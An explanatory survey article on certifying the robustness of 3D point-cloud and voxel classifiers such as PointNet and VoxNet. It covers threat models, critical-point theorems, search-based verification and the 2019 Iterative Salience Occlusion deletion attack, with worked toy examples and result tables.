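# Certifying the robustness of 3D neural networks at a single input: which algorithms can guarantee that misclassified variants exist or do not exist

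## What it means to certify a 3D network at one input

Robustness certification of a 3D neural network means proving, for one given shape, that no change of a stated kind alters the label that the network assigns to it. For example, the shape might be a car recorded by another vehicle's laser scanner, and the change might be the loss of up to ten points from the recording. Testing alone cannot prove this, because a recording of 1,024 points has more than 10²³ subsets of ten points, far too many to test the network with each one removed. A certificate must therefore cover the untested cases by proof. Showing that misclassified variants exist requires no such proof, because once somebody has found one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on it.

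Interest in proofs comes largely from the failures of defences that lack them. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) describes an arms race in which researchers publish a defence and others break it with a stronger attack. A proof that holds for every change within stated limits would end the race inside those limits.

### Point clouds, voxel grids and two basic networks

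A point cloud is an unordered set of n points in space, x = {x₁, …, xₙ}, that represents a shape or a scan. Each point is a triple of coordinates, sometimes with a colour or another measured value attached. Laser scanners produce point clouds directly, and software can sample one from the surface of a computer-drawn model. A voxel grid instead divides a cube into small cells and marks each cell by how likely it is to be occupied. Because the grid has a fixed size and order, convolutional networks developed for images can be adapted to it, but it loses any detail finer than a cell. A point cloud keeps that detail but has no order, so its n points can be listed in n! sequences, all of which should receive the same label.

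Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, got round the ordering problem with a maximum. PointNet first applies one small network h, a multi-layer perceptron, to each point on its own. The perceptron has layers of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units, so it turns three coordinates into 1,024 features. For each feature k, PointNet then keeps only the largest value that any point attains:

uₖ(x) = max { hₖ(x₁), …, hₖ(xₙ) }

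These 1,024 maxima form the global feature u(x), which does not depend on the order of the points. A fully connected head, with layers of 512 and 256 units, turns the global feature into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the label, N(x). Removing a point that supplies none of the maxima does not change the label, and the study of critical points starts from this fact.

The full version of PointNet adds two T-Nets, small subnetworks that bring differently oriented shapes into a common position. The first T-Net computes a 3 × 3 matrix from the whole cloud, and PointNet multiplies every point by it. The second does the same with a 64 × 64 matrix, applied to the 64 features that each point has at an intermediate layer. Each T-Net is a miniature PointNet, with its own shared perceptron, maximum over the points and fully connected layers. Together they raised accuracy on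 the ModelNet40 benchmark from 87.1 to 89.2 percent. They matter far more for certification than for accuracy, because moving one point can alter the matrix and, through it, the features of every other point. Without T-Nets, the move would affect only that point's own features.

*VoxNet* (Maturana and Scherer, 2015) represents an object as voxels. It lays a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 cells over the object and counts how many sensor beams end in each cell (hits) and how many pass through it (passes). One of its three formulas for a cell's value is (hits + 1) / (hits + passes + 2), which gives 0.5 for a cell that no beam has reached. Each hit moves the value towards 1, and each pass moves it towards 0. The simplest formula records only whether any beam ended in the cell.

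VoxNet's first layer slides 32 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 cells over this grid in steps of two cells, and its second applies 32 filters of size 3 × 3 × 3 to the result. A pooling layer then replaces each block of 2 × 2 × 2 values with its maximum, so each maximum covers eight neighbouring values, whereas PointNet takes the maximum over the entire object. A fully connected layer of 128 units processes the resulting 32 cubes of 6 × 6 × 6 values before the network computes the class scores.

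Four datasets recur in the measurements. ModelNet40 holds 12,311 computer-drawn models of man-made objects in 40 categories, 2,468 of them for testing, and comes from a larger collection introduced in *3D ShapeNets* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2014). ModelNet10 is a ten-category subset with 4,899 models, which Princeton University distributes with every object turned by hand to a common orientation. *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019) introduced ScanObjectNN, which contains 2,902 objects in 15 categories from scans of real rooms, including the holes and stray background that scanning produces. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) describes KITTI, a driving dataset with six hours of traffic recorded from a station wagon with cameras and a laser scanner.

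To test single-object classifiers on KITTI, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, cut 5,000 objects out of its hand-labelled boxes, keeping only those with enough points to be easily recognisable. They then trained networks to classify the objects as cars, trucks or others.

A certificate for a ModelNet40 chair applies to a cleaner shape than a scanner would produce, because ModelNet40's shapes are drawn. Drawn and scanned shapes differ greatly. When Uy and colleagues trained PointNet on ModelNet40 and tested it on their scans, it labelled 42.3 percent of the objects correctly, even though they had removed the background and kept only the 11 categories that the two datasets share. When they trained it on the scans themselves, with all 15 categories, it labelled 79.2 percent correctly.

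### Robustness at one input

The definitions are easier to check on something tiny. Take four points, with height as the last coordinate:

A = (0, 0, 0.9), B = (0, 0, 0.8), C = (0.3, 0, 0.3), D = (−0.3, 0, 0.1)

The example network is in the style of PointNet and has one feature, the height of a point. Its global feature u is the height of the highest point, which is 0.9 here. The head returns "lamp" if u exceeds 0.5 and "table" otherwise, so it classifies the cloud as a lamp. A is the cloud's only critical point, meaning the only point whose removal changes u.

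A threat model fixes which changes a guarantee considers. Write Sᵣ(x) for the set of all variants of x that the threat model allows with a change of size at most r, for instance all clouds that remain after the deletion of at most r points. The network is pointwise robust at x for size r if

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ in Sᵣ(x).

A variant that violates the equation is an adversarial example. The equation requires only that the label stay the same, so a network can satisfy it while consistently mistaking a lamp for a table. If the network labels the original input correctly, a changed label is wrong as long as the variant still represents the same kind of object.

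The smallest adversarial change, r*, is the least r for which Sᵣ(x) contains an adversarial example, or infinity if there is no such r. For point deletion, Wicker and Kwiatkowska define the problem as finding a subset x′ of x that receives a different label and minimises the number of missing points, |x| − |x′|. A cloud of n points has 2ⁿ − 1 proper subsets, too many to check one by one for any realistic n.

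In practice r* is usually unknown, and methods bound it from above and below. An attack that succeeds with r changes proves r* ≤ r, because it produces a member of Sᵣ(x) with another label. A certificate for r proves r* > r, because it rules out any such member. In the toy cloud, deleting A and B leaves C as the highest point at 0.3 and turns the lamp into a table, so r* ≤ 2. After any single deletion, at least one of A and B remains, u is at least 0.8 and the label does not change, so r* > 1 and therefore r* = 2. On a larger network there may well be a gap between the two bounds. For example, a successful attack with 30 deletions and a certificate for 4 would leave r* anywhere from 5 to 30.

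A failed attack or a failed proof changes neither bound. An attacker who deletes two of the four points at random has a one in six chance of picking A and B, so five independent attempts all miss the pair about 40 percent of the time, but the lamp is no more robust when they do. A proof can also fail when no misclassified variant exists. Suppose a verifier uses only the fact that, whichever points remain, the highest of them is at least as high as the lowest point of the original cloud, at 0.1. This is true but too weak to rule out "table", so the verifier issues no certificate for one deletion, although the network withstands any single deletion.

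### Soundness, completeness and chance

The crude verifier is still sound, meaning it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example, but it is not complete. A complete method, given enough time, always either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. For four points, such a method can try every subset.

It is easy to build an unsound method by accident. For example, a method that considered only the critical points of the original cloud would delete A, find that the label is still "lamp", and certify the cloud for two deletions as well, without checking B, which becomes critical once A is deleted.

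Many practical verifiers give up completeness to gain speed. In the usual procedure, as Lorenz and colleagues describe it, the verifier encloses all permitted variants of the input in a simple convex shape, carries that shape through the network layer by layer, and checks whether every output in the final region yields the correct label. The method is sound as long as the enclosure includes every real variant. However, the final region usually also contains outputs that no real variant produces. If one of these has a wrong label, the verifier may fail to prove that a robust input is robust. Exact methods, which translate the network into constraints for a solver, avoid this problem, but in 2021 Lorenz and colleagues considered point cloud networks too complex for them.

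Papers use the word "verification" differently. Wicker and Kwiatkowska reserve it for algorithms that guarantee that they will find a minimal adversarial example or, if they find none, that none exists. They class all other algorithms as heuristic search. The incomplete verifiers of Lorenz and colleagues would not meet this definition, even though their certificates are proofs.

Certificates also differ in whether they depend on chance. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls a guarantee deterministic if the certified sizes are always correct, and probabilistic if a certified size can be wrong with error probability α. The paper notes that with α = 0.001, about one certificate in a thousand may be false. This error comes from the method's own random sampling. A correct certificate still rules out every successful change within the threat model, but an incorrect one may miss many,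 so α is not the share of changes that succeed.

The toy cloud can show where the error comes from. Suppose a new classifier labels each pair of points with the toy network and returns the majority label. Five of the six pairs contain A or B, so "lamp" wins with a share of 5/6. An algorithm that counts all six pairs computes this share exactly. One that draws pairs at random has to estimate it, and an unlucky draw can make it overestimate the lead and certify more robustness than the true share justifies. In either case the certificate applies only to the majority classifier and not to the toy network, which is the base classifier, the original network on which the voting scheme is built.

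Researchers usually compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the method certifies for a stated size of change. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the threat model, subject to the method's error probability if it has one.

### Access to the network

A white-box method has access to the network's weights and internal values. A black-box method can only choose inputs and observe outputs. Some interfaces return a score for every class and others return only the winning label, which makes a considerable difference. Wicker and Kwiatkowska call both cases "black-box", along with the extreme case in which an attacker has only a fixed collection of input-output pairs.

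Suppose the toy network reports u − 0.5 as its score for "lamp". Deleting A lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.3, so an attacker who sees scores can learn from a single query that A matters. An attacker who sees only labels gets "lamp" for all four single deletions and has no hint about where to continue.

With less access to the network, an attack mostly needs a longer search, and any misclassified variant it finds is just as valid. Less access limits a certificate more severely. If the method can assume nothing about the inside of the network, an untried variant could have any label, so certifying the network requires querying every variant. This is feasible for deleting one of 1,024 points, but impossible for small movements of the points, because there are infinitely many.

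Two approaches recur in the literature. Verifiers that compute linear bounds use the network's weights. Voting schemes need only its predicted labels, but their guarantee applies to a new classifier whose construction is known. Zhang and colleagues point out that a customer who can only query someone else's network for predictions can run their voting scheme.

### Threat models

The simplest threat models count points. An adversary may delete, add or modify at most r of them, where modifying a point means replacing it by any other point, however far away. Zhang and colleagues also allow all three at once and measure the change from x to x′ as

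d(x, x′) = max(|x|, |x′|) − |x ∩ x′|.

Deleting five points gives d = 5, and so does adding five. Deleting one point and adding another gives d = 1, because the pair counts as one modification. In a voxel grid, emptying an occupied cell corresponds to deleting a point. One cell can contain several points of the original scan, so counts of cells and counts of points are not directly comparable.

Another group of threat models lets every point move a little. The l∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the l2 distance is the square root of the sum of all squared coordinate changes. Wicker and Kwiatkowska argue against both as measures for 3D data, because a small l∞ change to a voxel grid can give every empty cell a slight probability of containing something, which is unrealistic, and shifting all points of a cloud in different directions can destroy the structure people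 recognise it by. The second objection is weak when the movements are tiny, and the error of a real sensor may well displace every point slightly, so these distances are still used.

The remaining threat models transform the whole shape by a rule with one or a few parameters. Rotation turns it by an angle. Shearing slides its horizontal layers sideways in proportion to their height, twisting turns each layer by an angle that grows with height, and tapering shrinks or widens the layers along the axis. The size of the change is the range allowed for each parameter, for example all angles up to 5 degrees. Every point moves, possibly a long way, but an adversary chooses only the parameters.

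For the toy lamp, the smallest adversarial change depends heavily on the threat model:

| Permitted change | Smallest change that turns the lamp into a table |
|---|---|
| Deleting points | 2 points (A and B) |
| Adding points | none exists |
| Modifying points | 2 points (A and B) |
| Any mixture of the three | d = 2 |
| Moving all points, l∞ distance | 0.4 |
| Moving all points, l2 distance | 0.5 |
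| Tilting about a horizontal axis (the second coordinate) | about 56.3 degrees |
| Rotating, twisting or tapering about the vertical axis, shearing sideways | none exists |

Adding points can only raise the maximum, so no number of added points turns this lamp into a table, but deleting two points is enough. If points are moved instead, A has to sink by 0.4 and B by 0.3. The l∞ distance is the larger of these, 0.4, and the l2 distance is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. Tilting the cloud by an angle θ lowers A to 0.9 cos θ, which falls to 0.5 at about 56.3 degrees.

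A guarantee covers only one set of variants. The lamp keeps its label under every tilt up to 56 degrees, at which point A has moved about 0.85 from its original place. It loses its label under a far smaller movement that lowers A by 0.4 and B by 0.3. The guarantee for tilts does not cover this movement, because no tilt produces that cloud. Zhang and colleagues state that certificates for rotations do not apply to an adversary who adds, deletes or modifies points, and Lorenz and colleagues note the converse, that certificates for a few changed points do not apply to rotations.

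The exception is when one threat model contains another, because a certificate for the larger one also covers the smaller. A certificate for any mixture of up to r additions, deletions and modifications covers r deletions alone, because the mixed set includes every cloud that r deletions can produce. Similarly, a certificate for l∞ distance r covers l2 distance r, since no coordinate can change by more than the l2 distance. An l2 certificate for r gives a much weaker l∞ guarantee. All 3n coordinates may change at once, so it guarantees an l∞ distance of only r/√(3n), which is about 0.009 for 1,024 points and r = 0.5.

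## 2017 to 2018: critical points and the first claim of robustness

Qi and colleagues gave the first robustness guarantee for a point cloud network in the paper that introduced PointNet. They proved that a large family of clouds has exactly the same global feature as a given cloud x, and therefore gets the same label. The proof applies to PointNet without T-Nets. In that version, the label depends on x only through the maxima u₁(x), …, u_K(x), where K is the number of features.

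Two sets of points mark the limits of the family. For each feature, pick one point of x that attains the maximum. The picked points form the critical set C. The upper-bound shape U contains every point p in space, whether or not it belongs to x, for which hₖ(p) ≤ uₖ(x) in all K features. The theorem then states that

if C ⊆ T ⊆ U, then u(T) = u(x), and C has at most K points.

For each feature k, uₖ(T) equals uₖ(x). It is at least uₖ(x) because T contains C, which includes a point that attains uₖ(x). It is at most uₖ(x) because T lies within U, where no point exceeds uₖ(x) in feature k. C has at most K points because each feature contributes one, and often fewer because a single point can attain several maxima.

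Picking one point per feature matters when points tie for the maximum. Wicker and Kwiatkowska instead define critical points by removal, which gives the same set as long as there are no ties. If the toy lamp had a second point at height 0.9, removing either one alone would change nothing, so neither would be critical under their definition, but removing both would lower u to 0.8. The set C in the theorem avoids this problem because it always includes one of the two.

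### What the theorem certifies

For deletions outside the critical set C, the theorem is already an exact certificate. A single pass through the network identifies C, and deleting any combination of the other points does not change the label. In the toy lamp, the critical set contains only point A, so points B, C and D can be deleted in any combination. In a cloud of 2,048 points with 500 critical ones, the certificate covers 2¹⁵⁴⁸ different deletions. It also covers adding any number of points inside U, or moving a non-critical point anywhere within U.

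This is still not a certificate for "any r deletions", even for r = 1, because an adversary could delete a critical point. At least one entry of the global feature would then fall to the next-highest value. Whether the label changes depends on the head, and the theorem makes no assumptions about the head.

The limit of K points on the critical set is also weak at realistic sizes. PointNet has K = 1,024 features, so the theorem allows every point in a cloud of 1,024 to be critical. Wicker and Kwiatkowska found much smaller critical sets in 1,000 test shapes of 2,048 points each, typically 450 to 500 points, or roughly a quarter of the cloud.

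Lorenz and colleagues object that this kind of robustness holds only for the concrete samples and leaves out adversarial transformations. The first objection applies to the pictures of U more than to the theorem, which covers every cloud between C and U. Qi and colleagues drew U by passing points from a cube through the network and keeping those that satisfied the inequalities, but testing a finite set of points cannot show whether all the points between them also satisfy the inequalities. The second objection is correct, since rotating a shape generally moves its critical points, and the rotated cloud then no longer contains C.

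The proof as it stands does not cover networks with T-Nets, because it assumes that h's output for a point does not depend on the other points in the cloud. A point that supplies none of the 1,024 final maxima may still supply a maximum inside a T-Net, so deleting it can change the global feature.

Applying the argument three times repairs it. If T keeps the critical points of the first T-Net and stays within that network's upper-bound shape, the 3 × 3 matrix does not change. The second T-Net then receives the same values for every surviving point. If T meets the same condition for the second T-Net, the 64 × 64 matrix does not change either, and the original proof applies to the final maximum. Each of the three maxima has 1,024 entries, so the limit on the size of the protected set rises to 3,072 points, which is more than the clouds in these experiments contain.

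### The random-dropping test

Qi and colleagues concluded from the theorem that small corruptions are "not likely to change the output of our network", and they tested this by deleting points at random. They used the ModelNet40 test shapes, with 1,024 points each, and the version of PointNet without T-Nets, which had 87.1 percent accuracy before any points were deleted. Deleting half the points lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points when they had chosen the 1,024 points by furthest point sampling, which spreads them evenly over the surface, and by 3.8 when they had chosen them at random. In a separate comparison, deleting half the points lowered PointNet's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while VoxNet's fell from 86.3 to 46.0 percent even though it averaged its predictions over 12 viewpoints.

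Adding points also reduced accuracy only slightly. It stayed above 80 percent when a fifth of the points were outliers scattered through the surrounding sphere, provided that the network was trained on data that included outliers.

Qi and colleagues explained the result by the critical set, but the theorem hardly ever applies to the clouds in this test. If 450 of 2,048 points are critical, the probability that randomly deleting half the cloud leaves all of them in place is below 10⁻¹³⁵. Almost every trial therefore removes many critical points and changes the global feature. More plausibly, when a critical point is deleted, a neighbouring point with nearly the same feature values usually remains, and the small difference does not change the head's prediction.

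Random deletion also measures the wrong quantity for an adversarial setting. Write D for a set of r deleted points. The test estimates an average, whereas robustness depends on the worst case:

- accuracy under random deletion = the average, over all shapes x, of the share of sets D after which the label is correct
- accuracy under adversarial deletion = the share of shapes x whose label is correct after every D

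Robustness to random deletion and robustness to adversarial deletion can differ greatly. If a lamp has 1,024 points and only ten lie above 0.5, the toy network changes its label only when all ten are deleted. Deleting 512 points at random removes all ten in about one trial in a thousand, so the network would appear almost perfectly robust in a random test. An adversary can change the label by deleting only those ten points, less than one percent of the cloud.

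Wicker and Kwiatkowska confirmed the result for randomly removed points on ModelNet40, where the accuracy of their retrained PointNet fell from 82.5 to 78.2 percent with half the points missing. But they rejected the conclusion drawn from it, arguing that a small critical set is a weakness because an attacker can use it to choose which few points to remove. They based their 2019 search for small occlusions on this idea.

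### Verifying image networks by search

The 2019 work also drew on research on image classifiers that tried to turn the search for adversarial examples into a proof. An attack usually follows one promising direction and stops, but a proof by search has to cover every permitted variant. An image with real-valued pixels has infinitely many variants, so the search needs a finite set that represents them all.

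Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a region around the image in which every variant should have the same label. They then choose a set of small steps, called manipulations, that each raise or lower some of the values by a fixed amount. Their tool, DLV, applies these manipulations repeatedly until it leaves the region, checking the label after each step.

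If no label changes, the network is safe for those steps. It is safe for the whole region only if the steps are minimal, meaning that any label change within a step also appears at one of its two ends.

A small example in the paper shows what goes wrong otherwise. The network classifies points in a plane as above or below a curve, with more than 99 percent accuracy. For the input (3.59, 1.11) and a region extending 1.0 in each direction, steps of 1.0 give nine points to check: the input and its eight neighbours. All nine receive the same label, although the region also contains points with the other label.

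A pixel with 256 brightness levels in a digital image cannot change by less than one level, so steps of one level would need no further assumption. But if each pixel in a small grey image of 784 pixels can change by at most one level, there are already 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10³⁷⁴.

DLV instead refines the search layer by layer. It carries the region into the next layer and uses Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, to find finer steps there that reproduce each earlier step. If a search with the finer steps finds no change of label, a search with the coarser ones wouldn't either. In the plane example, searching the first hidden layer revealed the change that checking the nine points had missed.

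The method then scaled to networks far beyond exact solvers such as Reluplex, which at the time handled about 300 ReLU units (units that replace negative values by zero). It did so by taking shortcuts:

- DLV examines only some of the values in a layer, chosen by a rule of thumb. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it declared images safe after considering up to 40 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer.
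- It divides these values into groups and assumes that the groups act independently. With three settings per value, 40 values have about 10¹⁹ combinations, while eight groups of five have only 243 each.
- It accepts finer steps that reproduce the earlier ones approximately, because exact reproduction made the steps too small to search.

The shortcuts do not affect the validity of a misclassified image that DLV finds. But a verdict of "safe" for the whole region depends on all three shortcuts and on minimal steps, which Huang and colleagues say are impractical to compute. They also report that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features.

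*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) removed the need for access to the network's internals. Its method finds visually prominent spots in the image with SIFT, a standard algorithm that predates deep learning, and treats the search for a misclassified variant as a two-player game. One player picks a spot, and the other picks pixels near it and raises or lowers them by a fixed amount τ. The game continues until the label changes or the image leaves the permitted region.

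Monte Carlo tree search plays this game many times and favors moves that have led to adversarial examples close to the original. If the players cooperate and the search explores the whole tree, it finds the closest adversarial example on the grid, which contains all images whose values differ from the original's by multiples of τ.

No search gets that far in practice, because the game has, by the paper's estimate, roughly 1000²⁰ states for small images and 50000¹⁰⁰ for the larger ones in ImageNet. The program instead stops after a set number of rounds, such as 10 or 20, without improving its best example, so its result proves only an upper bound on r*.

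It worked well as an attack. On a traffic-light classifier that had won a public competition, it caused misclassifications by changing an average of 4.85 of 37,632 input values, at 0.3 seconds per image. In one case, changing a single pixel made the classifier label a red light as green with 90 percent confidence. On MNIST, with searches limited to a minute, it changed 14.1 values on average, compared with 8.5 in published results for a white-box attack. This suggests that the searches often stopped before finding the smallest possible number of changes.

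### From the grid to the space between

Even a complete search of the grid leaves out the images between its points. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the work of Wicker and colleagues and its successor with closing this gap by means of a Lipschitz constant, a limit ħ on how fast the network's confidence can change. For every class c and any two inputs x and x′, it requires

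|N_c(x′) − N_c(x)| ≤ ħ · ‖x′ − x‖,

where N_c is the confidence in class c and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the inputs.

Suppose that at every grid image the original class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least g. Moving less than g/(2ħ) from a grid image changes each score by less than g/2, so the label stays the same. If every image in the region is that close to a grid image, checking the grid is enough.

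The condition that Wicker and colleagues state is harder to use. They require τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, where ℓ is the smallest change in confidence that accompanies any change of label, over all possible inputs. If a network's confidence varies continuously, two almost identical images on either side of a decision boundary have different labels but almost the same confidence, so ℓ is zero and no positive step size qualifies. They suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, which gives a positive number, but one that cannot be used in a proof. Using the lead g at the grid images avoids this problem, but still requires a Lipschitz constant, which queries alone cannot establish.

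Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, developed the game into a method that bounds r* from both sides. They call r* the maximum safe radius. When the players cooperate, the value of the game is the distance r_grid to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. Let e be the greatest distance from any image in the region to its nearest grid image. On a grid fine enough for each image to share the label of its nearest grid image, every adversarial example has an adversarial grid image within distance e, and so

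r_grid − e ≤ r* ≤ r_grid.

The search rarely finishes, so r_grid itself has to be bounded. Monte Carlo tree search looks for adversarial examples, and the distance to any it finds is an upper bound. One such example, a traffic sign whose label changes from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" at an l2 distance of 0.88, proves that r* ≤ 0.88 for that image. Admissible A* provides a lower bound. It examines candidates in order of a distance estimate that is never too high, so once it has ruled out everything below some distance, r_grid cannot be smaller than that distance. Both bounds hold whenever the user stops the program, and they tighten the longer it runs.

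In a second version of the game, the player who picks the features works against the player who changes the pixels. The value of this game measures feature robustness, Wu and colleagues' term for how far the choice of features can keep adversarial examples away.

They state that their guarantees do not extend to l0, the number of changed values, which is the distance closest to counting deleted points. However, deletion does not need the Lipschitz argument, because each point is either present or absent and there are therefore no inputs between the grid points to account for. The only obstacle to an exact search is the number of subsets.

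## 2019: a search for the smallest occlusion that changes the label

In June 2019 Wicker and Kwiatkowska presented Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), which searches for a small set of deletions that makes a 3D network change its label. ISO deletes critical points until the label changes, then restores any points it did not need to delete. The paper claims that, unlike an ordinary attack, ISO is guaranteed to find the smallest set of deletions that changes the label, if any set does, given enough time.

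### One form for both kinds of network

ISO has to work on point clouds and on voxel grids, so the paper starts from what PointNet and VoxNet have in common. Each network computes features from the input, pools them by keeping only the largest values, and passes the result to fully connected layers. In symbols,

N(x) = M(L(x)),

where L does everything up to and including the pooling, and M is the fully connected head. In PointNet, L(x) is the global feature u(x). In VoxNet, it is the 32 pooled cubes written out as one long vector. The paper leaves out multi-view networks, which classify a shape from pictures taken all around it. Robustness tools for images already apply to them, and a vehicle rarely sees an object from every side.

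Wicker and Kwiatkowska measured the size of a change by counting the points it affects. With the network split in two, the obvious attack would be to fool M with an established method and then look for an input that produces the altered features. They rejected this because the most popular methods minimise the l2 or l∞ distance and so tend to shift every point a little, which they consider unsuitable for 3D data. When points are removed instead, those that remain stay exactly where they were, and the shape keeps most of its structure. Missing points are also normal in scanning, since a sensor usually sees an object from one side, with parts of it hidden, and its readings vary from one scan to the next.

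ISO therefore searches for r* under point deletion. To avoid trying every subset, it concentrates on the critical set,

C(x) = { p ∈ x : L(x ∖ p) ≠ L(x) },

where x ∖ p is the cloud without the point p. With L in place of PointNet's global feature, the definition also applies to voxel grids.

### The algorithm

The user supplies the network N, the cloud x, its label y and a stopping rule g. ISO keeps a working copy x′, which begins as the whole cloud (line 2 of the printed algorithm), and repeats the following pass until g ends the search:

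1. Compute the critical set of x′ (line 4) and arrange it in an order based on salience, meaning how much each point matters to the network (line 5). The paper leaves the ranking rule open but assumes that it never returns the same order twice until it has used all the others.
2. Go through the critical points in that order (lines 6 to 10). Stop as soon as x′ has a wrong label. Until then, delete each point unless its deletion would raise the network's confidence in y.
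3. Go through all the points deleted so far (lines 11 to 13). Put a point back if x′ has a wrong label with that point included.
4. If x′ has a wrong label and g does not yet end the search, return to the whole cloud and try another order (lines 14 and 15). If the label is still y, keep the thinned cloud and begin the next pass from there.

ISO recomputes the critical set on each pass, so it can delete points that were not critical at the start, such as B in the toy lamp.

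The stopping rule g can end the search when the confidence in y has fallen by a chosen amount, when any wrong label appears, when one particular wrong label appears, or when a time limit is reached. The printed algorithm conflicts with the paper's text. Line 3 repeats the loop while g is true, but in the text g returns true once the search is over. The text must be right, because if the search ended when g turned false, line 15 would replace a successful example with the original cloud just before ISO returned its answer.

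Line 15 also discards an earlier success whenever ISO restarts with a new order. A search over many orders therefore needs a slight change that Wicker and Kwiatkowska mention, which makes the algorithm return the best example found in a given time.

### A run on four points

The toy lamp needs a second feature to show step 3 at work. Let u₁ be the height of the highest point, as before, and let u₂ be the largest first coordinate of any point. The network's score for "lamp" is

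s = u₁ − 0.5 + 0.1 · u₂,

and it returns "lamp" if s is positive and "table" otherwise. The four points are still A = (0, 0, 0.9), B = (0, 0, 0.8), C = (0.3, 0, 0.3) and D = (−0.3, 0, 0.1). A supplies the first maximum and C the second, so the critical set is {A, C}. Deleting A would lower s by 0.10 and deleting C by 0.03, so a ranking by loss of score puts A first.

| Step | Points left | s | Label |
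|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D | 0.43 | lamp |
| First pass: delete A | B, C, D | 0.33 | lamp |
| Delete C | B, D | 0.30 | lamp |
| Second pass: delete B | D | −0.43 | table |
| Try putting A back | A, D | 0.40 | lamp, so A stays out |
| Try putting B back | B, D | 0.30 | lamp, so B stays out |
| Put C back | C, D | −0.17 | table, so C returns |

The first pass deletes both critical points, A and C, without changing the label, and restoring either one would not change it. In the remaining cloud {B, D}, B supplies both maxima, so the second pass deletes it and the label changes. ISO can then restore C without reverting the label, so it ends with two deletions, A and B. This is the minimum, because no single deletion changes the label.

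### With and without access to the weights

The white-box version finds the critical points in one pass through PointNet by identifying which points supply the maxima. The black-box version deletes each point once, then puts it back. If the deletion changes the output, the point is critical. For a cloud of 2,048 points, this takes 2,048 additional queries the first time ISO computes the critical set, and almost as many each time after that.

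"Black-box" here has to mean that the network outputs its confidence and not only a label, since step 2 compares the confidence before and after a deletion.

For voxel networks, the paper first defines a critical cell as one whose value after the convolutions is at least as high as every other value in its pooling neighbourhood. But convolution mixes neighbouring cells, so every occupied cell contributes to some degree and is, strictly speaking, critical. Wicker and Kwiatkowska therefore ranked the cells by salience and treated the top 25 percent as critical, a share they chose to match PointNet's critical sets. The cut-off is a convention, and a cell just below it may still affect the label.

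### The two theorems

The paper's first theorem is that, in the black-box version, queries alone are enough to compute the critical set for an input x and a PointNet N if all weights in M are non-zero. According to the proof, deleting a critical point removes its contribution to L(x) and so changes the output, while deleting any other point changes neither L(x) nor the output.

The second theorem is that, for an input x and any network of the form M(L(x)), ISO finds the optimal adversarial example, meaning the one with the fewest deletions. This guarantee requires a stopping rule that ends the search only after ISO has checked every possible order of the critical set. The proof has two parts. First, the search is exhaustive, so it must find an adversarial example if one exists. Second, step 3 of the algorithm restores every point that ISO deleted unnecessarily, so each order yields the smallest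 possible set of deletions for that order.

If both theorems hold, ISO is complete for deletions, and a finished search that finds no adversarial example proves that none exists. Someone who knew a PointNet's structure but not its weights could then certify it using only queries. However, each proof is only a few sentences long and skips steps that need justification.

### What the experiments measured

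Wicker and Kwiatkowska retrained PointNet and VoxNet for 50 epochs on ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and the KITTI objects, then sampled 200 test objects to evaluate each model. ISO had 2 seconds per object on ModelNet10 and 5 seconds on ModelNet40. The baseline deleted each object's points one at a time in random order until the label was wrong.

The table below gives the accuracy in percent after a quarter or half of the input is deleted. VoxNet's input consists of occupied cells, so the deleted fractions are not directly comparable with PointNet's.

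| Network and dataset | Nothing deleted | 25%, random | 25%, ISO | 50%, random | 50%, ISO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet10 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 27 | 83.0 | 5 |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.5 | 79.4 | 17.9 | 78.2 | 4.1 |
| PointNet, KITTI | 73.0 | 72.5 | 49.5 | 72.0 | 37.5 |
| VoxNet, ModelNet10 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 1.0 | 66.9 | 0 |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | 76.1 | 60.9 | 0 | 39.1 | 0 |
| VoxNet, KITTI | 71.5 | 55.5 | 0 | 30.0 | 0 |

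PointNet classified 79.4 percent of the ModelNet40 objects correctly when a random quarter of the points was missing, but only 17.9 percent when ISO selected the quarter to remove. With 200 objects, sampling error on the second figure is about 5 percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap. VoxNet did worse, with its accuracy on ModelNet40 reaching zero once ISO had emptied about 6.5 percent of the occupied cells. At 75 percent deletion, all six models had zero accuracy under ISO, while PointNet still had 74.3 percent accuracy on ModelNet40 when the deletion was random.

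ISO ran under a time limit and did not check every order, so the second theorem does not apply to these runs. The accuracies under ISO are still upper bounds on accuracy under the worst possible deletions. The 17.9 percent of objects that kept their correct label may be robust to the loss of a quarter of their points, or ISO may have run out of time before finding a deletion that changes the label.

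The paper's summary of the table is slightly too strong. It puts the overestimate from random deletion at around 60 percent, which fits the four ModelNet models, where the gap averages 63 percentage points with a quarter of the data deleted. For PointNet on KITTI, the gap is only 23 points. The paper also states that every model fell below 10 percent accuracy with half the data deleted, but PointNet on KITTI still had 37.5 percent.

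### Critical sets and the speed of the collapse

Only about a quarter of a cloud's points are critical for PointNet, but its accuracy stays above zero after ISO deletes a quarter of the points, because other points become critical when the first ones disappear. Wicker and Kwiatkowska describe the decline as exponential. This fits the ModelNet40 figures, where deleting each of the first two quarters divides PointNet's accuracy by about 4.5. On KITTI, the same two steps divide it by only 1.5 and 1.3, and then it drops from 37.5 percent to zero.

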